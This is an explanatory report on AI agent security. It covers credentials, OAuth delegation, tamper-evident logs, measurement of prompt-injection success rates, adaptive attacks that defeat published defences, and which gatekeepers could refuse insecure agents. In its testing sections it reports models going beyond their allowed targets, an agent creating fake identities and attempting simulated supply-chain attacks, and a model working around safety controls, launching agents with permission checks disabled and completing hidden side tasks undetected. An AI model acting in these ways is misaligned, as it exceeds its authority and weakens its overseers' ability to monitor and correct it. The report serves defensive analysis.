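Agent security is harder for software to check than a certificate or a DMARC record, because it combines several different properties. Suppose Maria asks her agent to book a flight to Lisbon for at most $400. The agent connects to the tool server of an airline that has never dealt with it before. The airline's software might want to know six things:

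| Part of agent security | The airline's question | Can its software check when the agent connects? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, and who operates it? | Yes, if the airline trusts the issuer of the agent's credential |
| Delegated authority | Did Maria allow this purchase? | Yes, as far as the permission spells out its limits |
| Integrity of software and tools | Has anyone altered them? | Partly |
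| Record of actions | Could someone later establish what the agent did? | Partly |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Could a web page take over the agent? | No |
| Good behaviour in general | Will the agent do what Maria wants without harming others? | No |

### Who is acting?

Many agents have no identity of their own and log in as their users. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) calls this the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Members of the foundation, a nonprofit that develops login standards, told it about insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of those agents makes a bad decision, the company's records attribute it to the adjuster.

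The alternative is an agent credential, a cryptographic proof of which agent is acting, who operates it or on whose behalf it acts. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to build one from existing techniques. For Maria's agent, it could work like this:

1. The operator's system checks the agent's software and the machine it runs on, then issues a credential that ties the agent's identifier to a public key and soon expires.
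2. When the agent makes a request, the program around the AI model signs it with the matching private key. The signature covers the type of request, the address, a hash of the contents and the credential.
3. The airline checks that it trusts the issuer, that the credential is still valid and that the signature matches the request.

If someone changes the destination in the request before it reaches the airline, the signature no longer matches. An attacker could still copy the whole request and send it again, so the airline also has to reject old or repeated requests. Many agents today use an API key instead of a signature. An API key is a fixed string that works for anyone who copies it.

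The draft forbids giving the model itself any credentials, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal the private key. But it could still make the model request something harmful, and the surrounding program would sign that request like any other.

A company can easily check credentials it issued to its own agents. The airline's task is harder because it has to decide which of many unfamiliar issuers to trust. Browsers have root stores for this, but agents have no widely shared equivalent. According to the OpenID Foundation, organisations often rely on lists they compile by hand.

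The airline also can't conclude much from a missing credential, because the request might come from Maria herself or from an agent using her password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, notes that companies may struggle to tell the two apart, and that work on credentials that link agents to the consumers who own them is at an early stage.

### What did the user allow?

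OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without giving it the password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version of the protocol published in July, applies it to agents:

1. Maria's agent host sends the airline's tool server a request without any proof of permission.
2. The server refuses, and its reply tells the host where to find the authorization server, which handles logins and approvals. It should also list the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
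3. The host opens a browser window in which Maria logs in and approves those permissions.
4. The authorization server sends the host a code, which the host exchanges for an access token. The host must name the tool server it wants to use the token with.
5. The host attaches the token to each request, and the tool server checks that the token is valid and intended for that server.

Every server that follows these rules must perform the last check, which stops a malicious tool server from using Maria's token elsewhere. But the rules only recommend that hosts request the narrowest scopes they need. Authorization itself is optional, so a tool server open to everyone can still comply with the protocol.

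Scopes are also often crude. Permission to book flights, for example, may not limit the price. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that can express finer limits, such as one purchase of up to $400. Transaction tokens, which a service passes between its own internal systems, are valid for a single transaction, and a thief couldn't use a stolen one to raise a $390 payment to $3,900.

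A person or program still has to translate Maria's sentence into these permissions, and the draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not cover that step. If the host mistakenly requests a limit of $4,000 and Maria approves it without reading closely, the airline's software will not detect the error.

Long chains of agents are another difficulty. Maria's agent might pass the job to a specialist travel agent, which then contacts the airline. The OpenID Foundation says current token formats don't represent such chains well, so the airline may see only the last agent. The foundation wants each agent to pass on no more authority than it received, and most tokens to expire within minutes. Its members have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months.

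*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) raises the more basic objection that OAuth "authenticates the container" and not the agent inside it. A token may identify the travel app that Maria uses, but the app could be running thousands of agents with different instructions. Giving each agent its own identifier, as Kasselman and colleagues propose, would partly answer this objection. The airline could then block one misbehaving agent without blocking the whole app, but it still wouldn't know what instructions the agent had.

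### Unaltered tools and honest records

Code signing can show that nobody has altered a program since its developer released it. The developer computes a hash of the program and signs it. The agent host computes the hash again, checks it against the signature and refuses to run the program if they don't match.

Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does, need something similar. Because the model reads them, a malicious description can contain a prompt injection. The OpenID Foundation cites demonstrations in which a harmless-looking tool, such as one that supplies a random fact each day, changed its behaviour after the user began to trust it. The foundation recommends that tool providers sign their descriptions. A host could also store a hash of the description that Maria approved and ask her again if the description changed.

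A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the tool is safe, since a criminal can sign a malicious tool. A tool server can also change the software it runs without changing its description. Some computers have hardware that can sign a statement about which software they have loaded. Kasselman and colleagues list such statements among the evidence an operator might check before issuing a credential, but don't require them.

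The draft does require a record of what agents do. It must include at least the agent, the user if there is one, the tool, the requested action, the time and whether the system allowed the action. It must also reveal tampering. One way to do this, which Sharif describes, is to link each entry to the one before it. If *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, its hash is

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*eᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ*₋₁).

If the operator later changes entry 40 of 100, every hash from the fortieth onwards changes too. The operator could recompute them all, but anyone who had kept a copy of the old hash 100 would notice. This method can't detect an action that the operator never recorded, though. The airline could detect a missing action by comparing the agent's record with its own, but only if the action involved the airline.

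*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds that existing records often capture isolated events. An investigator would need to connect what Maria wanted, what she authorised and what the agent did. Even a perfect record would mainly help after something had gone wrong.

### Finished standards and drafts

The basic techniques are mostly finished standards, but the rules for applying them to agents are mostly drafts:

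| Document | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures | Signing individual requests | Finished IETF standard |
| OAuth 2.0 | Delegating limited access | Finished IETF standard |
| Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0 | Tying a token to one server | Finished IETF standard |
| OAuth 2.1 | Updating OAuth; basis of the Model Context Protocol's rules | IETF draft |
| Model Context Protocol authorization | Applying OAuth to agents and tool servers | Published, but optional |
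| Workload Identity Credentials | Tying an agent's identifier to its key | IETF draft at a late stage |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Combining these techniques for agents | Adopted as an IETF working group's draft |
| An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions | Connecting records of agents' actions | Early draft |

Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including the AI developer OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the login company Okta. An IETF working group adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, which can still change a great deal. The draft on credentials is further along. According to minutes of an IETF meeting in July, the remaining comments on it were about details, and its authors hoped to finish before the next meeting.

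NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should last beyond a single task. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a project to demonstrate working systems. On the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it still asks for comments.

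Most tool servers seem to have launched before any of this was in place. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 Model Context Protocol servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, signed messages or protection against repeated requests. Sharif is proposing a framework to fill these gaps, so an independent survey would be more convincing. Agents can still verify the domain name of any server that uses HTTPS.

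### Measuring prompt injection

No similar check exists for prompt injection. Researchers can only attack an agent many times and count how often they succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Repeated attempts are far less effective against a signature check. An attacker who made a billion billion guesses at a 128-bit key would have about three chances in a thousand billion billion of finding it.

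AI developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test covered 37 scenarios in which text planted in an agent's material was meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as leak private data. Gray Swan selected the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked against many models.

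| Model | Success after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Best model from another company | – | – | 9.2% |

Most other companies' models had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The best results are much better than those for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in another Gray Swan test succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

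The formula assumes that attempts are independent, in which case a 4.7% success rate would have grown to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

A low success rate can still be worth exploiting, because an attacker doesn't need to succeed against any particular person. Anthropic points out that the same malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes. At 0.1%, an attacker who reached 100,000 inboxes read by agents would take over about 100 agents.

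### Why one score isn't enough

An agent's security score depends heavily on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

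How often attacks succeed also depends on the product around the model. According to another VentureBeat article, 31.5% of attacks on a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded when it controlled a browser without safeguards, but only 0.5% did with safeguards. An airline that knew only the model's name couldn't tell which figure applied.

Different tests of the same model can also give different results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. The September system card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results.

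The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but even if 2.3% of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 5% of the time, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks hidden in material that agents read succeeded 2.9% to 3.8% of the time, depending on the model version. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks and tasks, so their results don't show whose agents are safer.

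The biggest problem is that most of these tests use attacks prepared in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. The researchers used automated methods that kept improving an attack based on how well the last version had worked, and held a competition with more than 500 people.

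The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that try to keep the model focused on the user's request had let through as few as 1% of standard attacks, but they let through over 95% of adaptive ones. In the human competition, people succeeded in every scenario, while the standard attack succeeded in none.

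Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone and gave attackers plenty of computing power, so their results don't measure how often criminals would defeat a current product with several layers of protection. The models have also improved since 2025. But Anthropic acknowledges that models usually do worse on attacks developed against them, so it leaves out of its comparison any model that the competitors had attacked directly. Fable 5.1 may therefore do worse against someone who studies it specifically.

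### Testing good behaviour

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it, for example by exceeding its instructions to finish a difficult task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack or use. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

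That result didn't hold in every other test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* highlights independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain free software. OpenAI included these findings in its system card but not in its launch announcement. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

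Anthropic studied the model behind Fable 5.1 in tests and in real use within the company. It found that the model sometimes worked around safety controls or started other agents with their permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model seemed to be trying to complete the user's task. But that rate still allows up to about 100 cases per million responses, and monitoring finds only what the monitors can recognise. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

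An independent tester could sign a statement that a model had passed its tests, and the airline could verify that signature in milliseconds. The signature would show who made the statement, but not whether the tests were good or whether the results applied to Maria's agent with its particular instructions and tools.

### What a credential is worth

A credential therefore shows who is acting, not that the agent is safe. Suppose a prompt injection in a travel blog makes Maria's agent book a flight she doesn't want. The request has a genuine signature and a valid token, so it passes every check. Phishing sites with valid certificates exploit a similar gap.

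HTTPS was worth having despite that gap, and agent credentials would also have narrow benefits. The airline could limit how many requests each agent makes and block one that behaves badly, and Maria could withdraw an agent's access without changing her password. After an incident, investigators could tell whether she or the agent had made the booking. The OpenID Foundation says resistance to prompt injection isn't enough, since an agent with too much access or no reliable record is dangerous in other ways.

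The comparison with HTTPS makes agent credentials look somewhat more useful than they are. HTTPS was designed mainly to stop network eavesdropping, and encryption mostly did so. Credentials do almost nothing to prevent prompt injection, one of the main dangers for agents. They could even make matters worse if people took "verified agent" to mean "safe agent", much as they took the browser padlock to mean that a site was safe.

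### Limits that software can enforce

A machine can check part of the behaviour problem if the system limits what an agent can do, regardless of the model's output. An agent that summarises email doesn't need permission to send any. If its token only allows reading, the mail server will reject any attempt to forward Maria's messages, even if a prompt injection has completely taken over the model. To keep the messages private, the agent must also have no other way to send information out, such as by visiting an attacker's website.

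Spending limits work the same way. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker takes over Maria's agent and spends everything it can, giving the agent access to a $20,000 account creates an expected loss of $200. A token for one purchase of up to $400 reduces that to $4. The token doesn't change the chance of a takeover, but it lets software reliably cap the damage.

NIST also suggests running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and programs it can reach, or having the user approve a plan in advance, which the system can then enforce. Asking for approval at every step is less reliable, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Kasselman and colleagues also insist that the authorization server confirm the user's decision and issue the permission, so that a tool server can verify it. They don't consider a click in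 the agent's own window sufficient.

These limits make agents less useful. If the flight that Maria approved sells out, an agent that must follow the plan exactly can't book the next one. Looser limits would allow this, but would also leave room for mistakes and attacks. For example, a hijacked agent with a $400 limit could still buy a bad flight for $399.

The airline can check only some of these limits. It can read the spending cap in a token and refuse a larger payment, but it can't normally see whether Maria's agent runs in a sandbox or whether the agent host enforces her plan. The host can check both, because it controls the environment the agent runs in.

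## Who could refuse an insecure agent?

Browser makers could enforce rules on websites because nearly every visit passed through one of a few browsers. AI agents have no single checkpoint like that. When Maria's agent books her flight to Lisbon, at least five kinds of company could stop it, and each sees a different part of what happens:

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
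| Agent host | The tool servers, their descriptions and every call to them | A tool server |
| The airline, or the network that delivers its site | The agent's requests, and a signature if there is one | The agent |
| Operating system, browser or app store | The app and the permissions it wants | The app, or its access to the screen and other apps |
| Card network | The card, the seller and the amount | The payment |
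| Maria's employer, if she uses its agent | The contract, the settings and perhaps a log | The whole product, or one tool server |

### Agent hosts and their directories

The leading assistants have directories of tool servers that users can connect to. Anthropic calls the entries connectors, and OpenAI calls them plugins. Anthropic's directory opened in July 2025 and had more than 200 entries when the company published *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*. The website DirJournal counted 369 on 19 June 2026.

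To get into Anthropic's directory, a developer submits the server's HTTPS address. Anthropic requires OAuth if the tools act on a user's account, but a server that offers only public data doesn't need a login. According to Anthropic's *Review criteria*, reviewers reject any tool that mixes reading with writing, and any tool description that contains hidden instructions or interferes with other tools. Software scans each submission, and by default Anthropic then lists the server with a "Community" label. Servers that seem especially useful may go to human reviewers, who try each tool before the server can get a "Verified" label.

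OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* are stricter about developers' identity. Only verified individuals and organisations can submit a plugin, and they must confirm their connection to any business they publish for. Anthropic tells developers to supply verified contact details and to make sure they control the server's domain, but it doesn't require them to prove control with a DNS record or a file on the site. The open MCP Registry, a separate public list of tool servers, does require such proof.

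Neither company's review establishes that a server is secure. Anthropic writes that verification "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools afterwards. Both companies also rely on labels that developers write themselves. Claude can run a tool labelled read-only without asking the user each time, but always asks before running one labelled destructive. A dishonest developer could label a tool read-only and use it to delete files, and the host would see only the call and the answer, not the deletion.

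A server that fails the review can still reach users, so refusing a listing is more like leaving a site out of search results than blocking it in the browser. According to Anthropic's *Directory vs custom*, people can add an unlisted server by entering its address, and it runs on the same infrastructure as a listed one. Claude doesn't recommend unlisted servers, though, and they lack some features, such as file transfers. ChatGPT shows a warning about servers that OpenAI hasn't reviewed. Archive, a company with such a server, tells its customers to tick "I understand and want to continue".

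Hosts could block all unlisted servers, since every call passes through their software. But companies use unlisted servers to connect agents to their own private systems, so hosts that blocked them all would lose business customers.

The main hosts' share of agent activity is hard to estimate. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek account for nearly 90% of the time people spend in AI assistant apps, according to the newsletter Sensemaker. That is about as concentrated as the browser market, but time spent in an app is a poor measure of agent activity. It leaves out the work an agent does while its user is asleep, and any agent that a company has built into its own systems.

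### Websites and Web Bot Auth

The airline can turn agents away at its own site, or have a content delivery network such as Cloudflare do it. Cloudflare recognises agents partly through Web Bot Auth, a way of signing web requests. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* explains that the agent's operator publishes its public key in a directory on its own domain and signs each request. Cloudflare checks the signature and then applies the website owner's settings, which may allow, block or challenge the agent. The signature identifies the operator, not Maria, and it doesn't show what she has allowed the agent to do.

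Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents", which act for individual users and come from platforms that sign their requests. Since 1 July 2026 Cloudflare has counted them as Verified, a status it also gives to search engine crawlers. To qualify as Verified, an operator must identify its agent honestly, either with signatures or by an older method such as publishing its internet addresses. The agent must also keep its requests to a reasonable number, follow the site's published instructions for bots, and have no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes. Cloudflare doesn't list resistance to prompt injection among these conditions.

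Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, written before the July change, objects that Cloudflare's list is centralised. Operators had to apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare dropped agents that became inactive. A small developer could therefore run an honest agent and still not get on the list.

Web Bot Auth was still a draft in September 2026, according to Prosopo (2026), a company that sells bot detection. Prosopo also says few organisations have measured how much of their traffic comes from agents. It advises setting rules for parts of a site rather than for types of visitor. A shop might let agents read its catalogue but keep them out of the checkout.

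Sites can easily recognise an agent that signs its requests, but an unsigned request might come from a person. The sample code in Edge's *Verified agents*, the documentation of another network, therefore scores unsigned visitors and blocks those that look automated. Suppose a shop gets a million visits from people and 20,000 from unsigned agents, and its software catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 0.5% of the people. It will block 18,000 agents and 5,000 potential customers, so more than a fifth of the visitors it blocks will be people.

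### Devices, payments and employers

Phones and computers usually require the user's permission before an app can record the screen or control other apps. An operating system could reserve these permissions for agents that met a security standard, and an app store could remove agents that didn't. This would work best for agents that run on the user's device. If Maria's agent runs on the host's servers, her phone can detect only that an app is exchanging messages with the company that made it, not which tool servers the agent uses.

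Refusing a popular assistant would also risk angering users. Sensemaker reports that ChatGPT's mobile app has reached a billion monthly users, many of whom would presumably blame the phone if the app stopped working. Google would also be in an awkward position because it makes both Android and Gemini, one of ChatGPT's main competitors.

Visa and Mastercard have enforced a security standard before, when they required online merchants to use HTTPS. In 2025 both announced systems for purchases by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the card number. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests, much as in Web Bot Auth, so a shop can check whether Visa has approved the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, deals with the user's permission. Maria would sign a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may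 buy and on what terms, and the companies handling the payment could check the purchase against it.

These systems protect only purchases that go through them. OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK* promises support for another standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets people pay inside ChatGPT. But OpenAI's current guidelines describe this instant checkout as a beta test open only to selected marketplaces. Other plugins must send the customer to the seller's own website to pay, and the card network may then process the payment as an ordinary purchase by a person. OpenAI and Anthropic also ban tools that transfer money.

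A card network that declined payments from unidentified agents would lose a small fee on each payment, but the shop would lose the whole sale, so shops would probably resist a strict rule. A card network also can't do anything about an agent that leaks private email, because no payment takes place.

Large employers have a more direct reason to be strict. Unlike the owner of a small website without HTTPS, a company whose agent leaks its files bears much of the damage itself. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) argues that concerns about security, rather than ability, increasingly keep companies from using agents. One example it gives is a purchasing agent that reads a malicious web page and agrees to pay absurd prices.

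Employers can also learn more about an agent host's security than an airline can. Before signing a contract, a company can ask how the host isolates its agents, limits their access and keeps records. Afterwards it can decide which tools its staff use. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator adds each connector for the organisation, and on Team plans other employees can request one. An employer that refuses a tool still has to do the work the tool would have saved, but it needn't worry about most of its staff leaving for a laxer employer. Its rules protect only its own staff, though, and help people like Maria at home only if the agent host offers everyone the same protections.

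### A rule introduced in stages

Agent hosts seem best placed to set rules for tool servers, and they could enforce them in stages, as Chrome did. Suppose a host that handles 10 million tool calls a day requires every tool server to prove that it controls its domain and to name the organisation that publishes it. Servers could prove domain control as they do in ACME. Somebody would have to verify the organisation's name once, but after that the host's software could check everything without human help.

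For the first month, the host tests every connection but blocks none, so it learns how many would fail. It then contacts the publishers of the failing servers and sets dates for three stages. The figures here are invented:

| Stage | Calls covered per day | Failing at first | Still failing when blocking starts | Share of all calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New listings | 50,000 | – | 0 | 0% |
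| Existing servers that handle money | 200,000 | 16,000 | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| All other servers | 9,750,000 | 585,000 | 97,500 | 0.98% |

The first stage breaks nothing, because a server that fails the check is never listed and nobody depends on it yet. The host can still learn from this stage by counting how many publishers give up and how many tell their users to add the server by its address instead.

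Under the current directory rules, the second stage would mostly cover servers for shopping and accounts, such as those of Instacart and TurboTax. If the host is willing to block at most 0.2% of its calls in any stage, this stage is well within the limit.

The third stage isn't, because the failure rate is again 1% but applies to almost 50 times as many calls. The host should therefore postpone the deadline and help the publishers of the most heavily used failing servers until the failure rate falls to about 0.2%.

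The host would also learn more from counting users whose tasks fail than from counting blocked calls. An agent might retry one blocked call 50 times, which would exaggerate a small problem, or switch to a different server without telling its user, which would hide a real one.

Chrome could apply its Certificate Transparency rule to new certificates and wait for the old ones to expire, but a connector has no expiry date. Anthropic says that when a developer moves a listed server to a new address, existing users stay connected to the old one. A rule that covers only new listings might therefore never apply to many of the servers already in use, so the last stage needs a deadline.

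The last stage must also include servers that users add by address, or the worst publishers will leave the directory. Companies' private servers could be exempt if an administrator vouches for them, much as Chrome exempted private CAs.

A criminal could still set up a company and pass the check. But after discovering the fraud, the host could remove everything from that publisher at once. The criminal would then need a new company rather than a new web address.

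### When nobody is there to read the warning

Chrome let users click through most of its warnings, so a mistaken warning did less harm. If an agent is sorting Maria's email at three in the morning, nobody will see a warning. The host could pass it to the AI model instead, but an attacker who had taken over the model could make it continue. The check therefore has to run outside the model and either block the connection or pause the task until Maria wakes up.

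False alarms do more harm when they block a connection. Chrome users could get past a mistaken warning, but an agent that can't get past a block fails every time the check is wrong. A host would therefore need a lower error rate than Chrome did to enforce a rule safely, and should probably begin with checks that have a clear answer, such as whether a server controls its domain.

Hosts can require a person's approval for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic says that connectors in finance, law, medicine and insurance must not take irreversible steps unless the user explicitly confirms them. But the more often Maria has to confirm something, the less use she gets from an agent that works while she sleeps.

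### Would hosts turn away business?

Agent hosts sell the agents they would police. An assistant that connects to more services is easier to sell, so a host has a reason to admit doubtful services. Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* says that listing is free and that no developer gets a faster review. This removes the temptation to favor developers who pay, but Anthropic still has a reason to want a bigger directory.

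Google had a similar conflict with HTTPS, since every site that Chrome blocked made Chrome less useful. Google blocked sites anyway, partly because attacks on its users were also bad for Google. Hosts have the same motive to be strict with tool servers, because people will blame the assistant if a connector steals their files. They have much less reason to be strict with their own agents. A host that found a weakness in its flagship agent would lose sales by withdrawing it, and no directory review covers that decision. The pressure would have to come from outside, for example from employers who refuse to buy the agent or websites that refuse to admit it.

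Users may also leave for a less careful host. The Decoder reports that about 20% of the people who use ChatGPT on the web in a given week also use Gemini. Suppose a host with 100 million users blocks a server that 1% of them need. If the same share of those million people already use a competitor, 200,000 of them can switch by opening another tab. Chrome faced the same first-mover risk, and starting with a small group of servers reduces it in the same way.

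It would help if the main hosts introduced the same rule at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic already both want tools labelled as read-only or destructive, reject hidden instructions, and refuse to list tools that transfer money. A rule about naming publishers would be a modest addition, and OpenAI already has most of that rule.

### Agents outside any host

Some people run agents themselves, with models they have downloaded. OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent running on its user's behalf, became very popular in early 2026. Hayum and colleagues describe such agents as often insecure and unreliable, yet widely used. Since anyone can change open-source software, a user can delete a check that gets in the way.

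HTTPS had a similar problem, since anyone could write a browser that ignored faulty certificates. It didn't matter much because hardly anyone used such a browser. OpenClaw's popularity suggests that we can't count on so few people using insecure agents. But an agent on somebody's own computer still needs other people's websites, accounts and payment systems to do most useful things, and their owners can refuse it.

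However, they would know little about an agent's security. OpenClaw users can sign their agents' requests just as anyone else can, and a signature doesn't show how secure an agent is. Hayum and colleagues point out that Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, protects the connection but doesn't establish who built the other agent or which model it uses. They want a standard way to verify at least who developed an agent, so that others could judge the agent by its developer's reputation. But the developer of a home-made agent may be a hobbyist with no established reputation.

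Refusing all unknown agents would be unfair to careful hobbyists and would strengthen the big hosts. A site could instead let them read public pages but require a better-known operator, or a person, for purchases and account changes.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

Requiring agents to identify themselves also makes it easier to shut out competitors. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional agent that could shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon, which launched AI agents of its own that year, told Perplexity to keep its agent out. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in Comet's user-agent string, a line of text that tells websites which browser is being used. Doing so would have let Amazon block the agent.

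According to Amazon's complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to avoid the block. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

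In March 2026 a federal judge, relying on laws against computer hacking, ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order, then overturned it on 4 August. The court's reasoning depended on how Perplexity's agent, Comet, works. Comet takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, but Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) concluded that it was the customer who "accessed" Amazon, with the agent as a tool.

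Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In practice, the ruling means retailers can't rely on hacking laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September.

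Amazon kept blocking agents itself. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law, so that dispute was still unresolved in late September.

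Amazon's security case may have merit, but the appeals court found the evidence for it limited. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon has also complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, which is a commercial objection. Its spokesperson wants agents to operate openly and to respect a shop's decision about whether to deal with them. A security baseline could require agents to operate openly, but requiring them to respect the shop's decision would let a shop turn away even a perfectly secure agent.

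A gatekeeper can use a security rule to exclude rivals. One test is whether it applies the rule to its own products and admits any competitor that complies. Chrome's HTTPS rules do fairly well on this test, since Google's own sites needed certificates too and anyone could get one free. OpenAI has a rule that plugins should offer something its own products can't already do. That rule fails the test, because making a competing plugin more secure wouldn't get it admitted.

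If shops use identification mainly to keep agents out, developers will have good reason to avoid it. Suppose a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself and detects 30% of those that don't. An agent that hides what it is will succeed 70% of the time, while one that identifies itself will never complete an order. Developers would do better by identifying their agents only if the shop admitted more than 70% of the agents that did so, or detected far more of the rest.

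## Could free credentials, better placement and mandates spread agent standards?

If shops block every agent they recognise, developers will hide their agents, so refusals alone won't spread a standard. HTTPS also had free certificates, hosting companies that switched it on for their customers, a slight advantage in Google's results and an order requiring US federal agencies to use it. In late 2026, agents have early versions of some of these. The most developed is cheap proof of identity, and identity was already the easiest part of agent security to check.

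### What a free credential would prove

Let's Encrypt could give certificates away because it automated the checks. A free issuer of agent credentials would also have to limit itself to facts that software can check, such as whether an operator controls a domain name. No program can establish that the operator is honest or that the agent resists prompt injection, and an issuer that paid people to investigate would have to charge for their work.

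The Agent Name Service (ANS), which the domain seller and hosting company GoDaddy helped to develop, comes closest to this model. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe how it works. Suppose Maria's airline wants to register version 1.4.2 of its booking agent:

1. The airline sends a registration authority the agent's domain name, version number and address, along with a public key.
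2. The authority uses ACME to check that the airline controls the domain.
3. The authority obtains an ordinary website certificate from a public CA, unless the airline already has one. A private CA issues a second certificate, which ties the airline's key to the name `ans://v1.4.2.booking.airline.example`.
4. The authority records the registration in a public, append-only log.
5. The airline adds DNS records that point to the log entry.

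The airline has to register again whenever it changes the agent's software.

Courtney and colleagues justify the design with the example of an attacker who registers a lookalike domain, gets a valid website certificate for it and poses as a supplier. But ANS only requires proof of control of a domain, so the attacker could register with ANS too. An honest supplier can add a stricter website certificate or a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a registered organisation, but both are optional.

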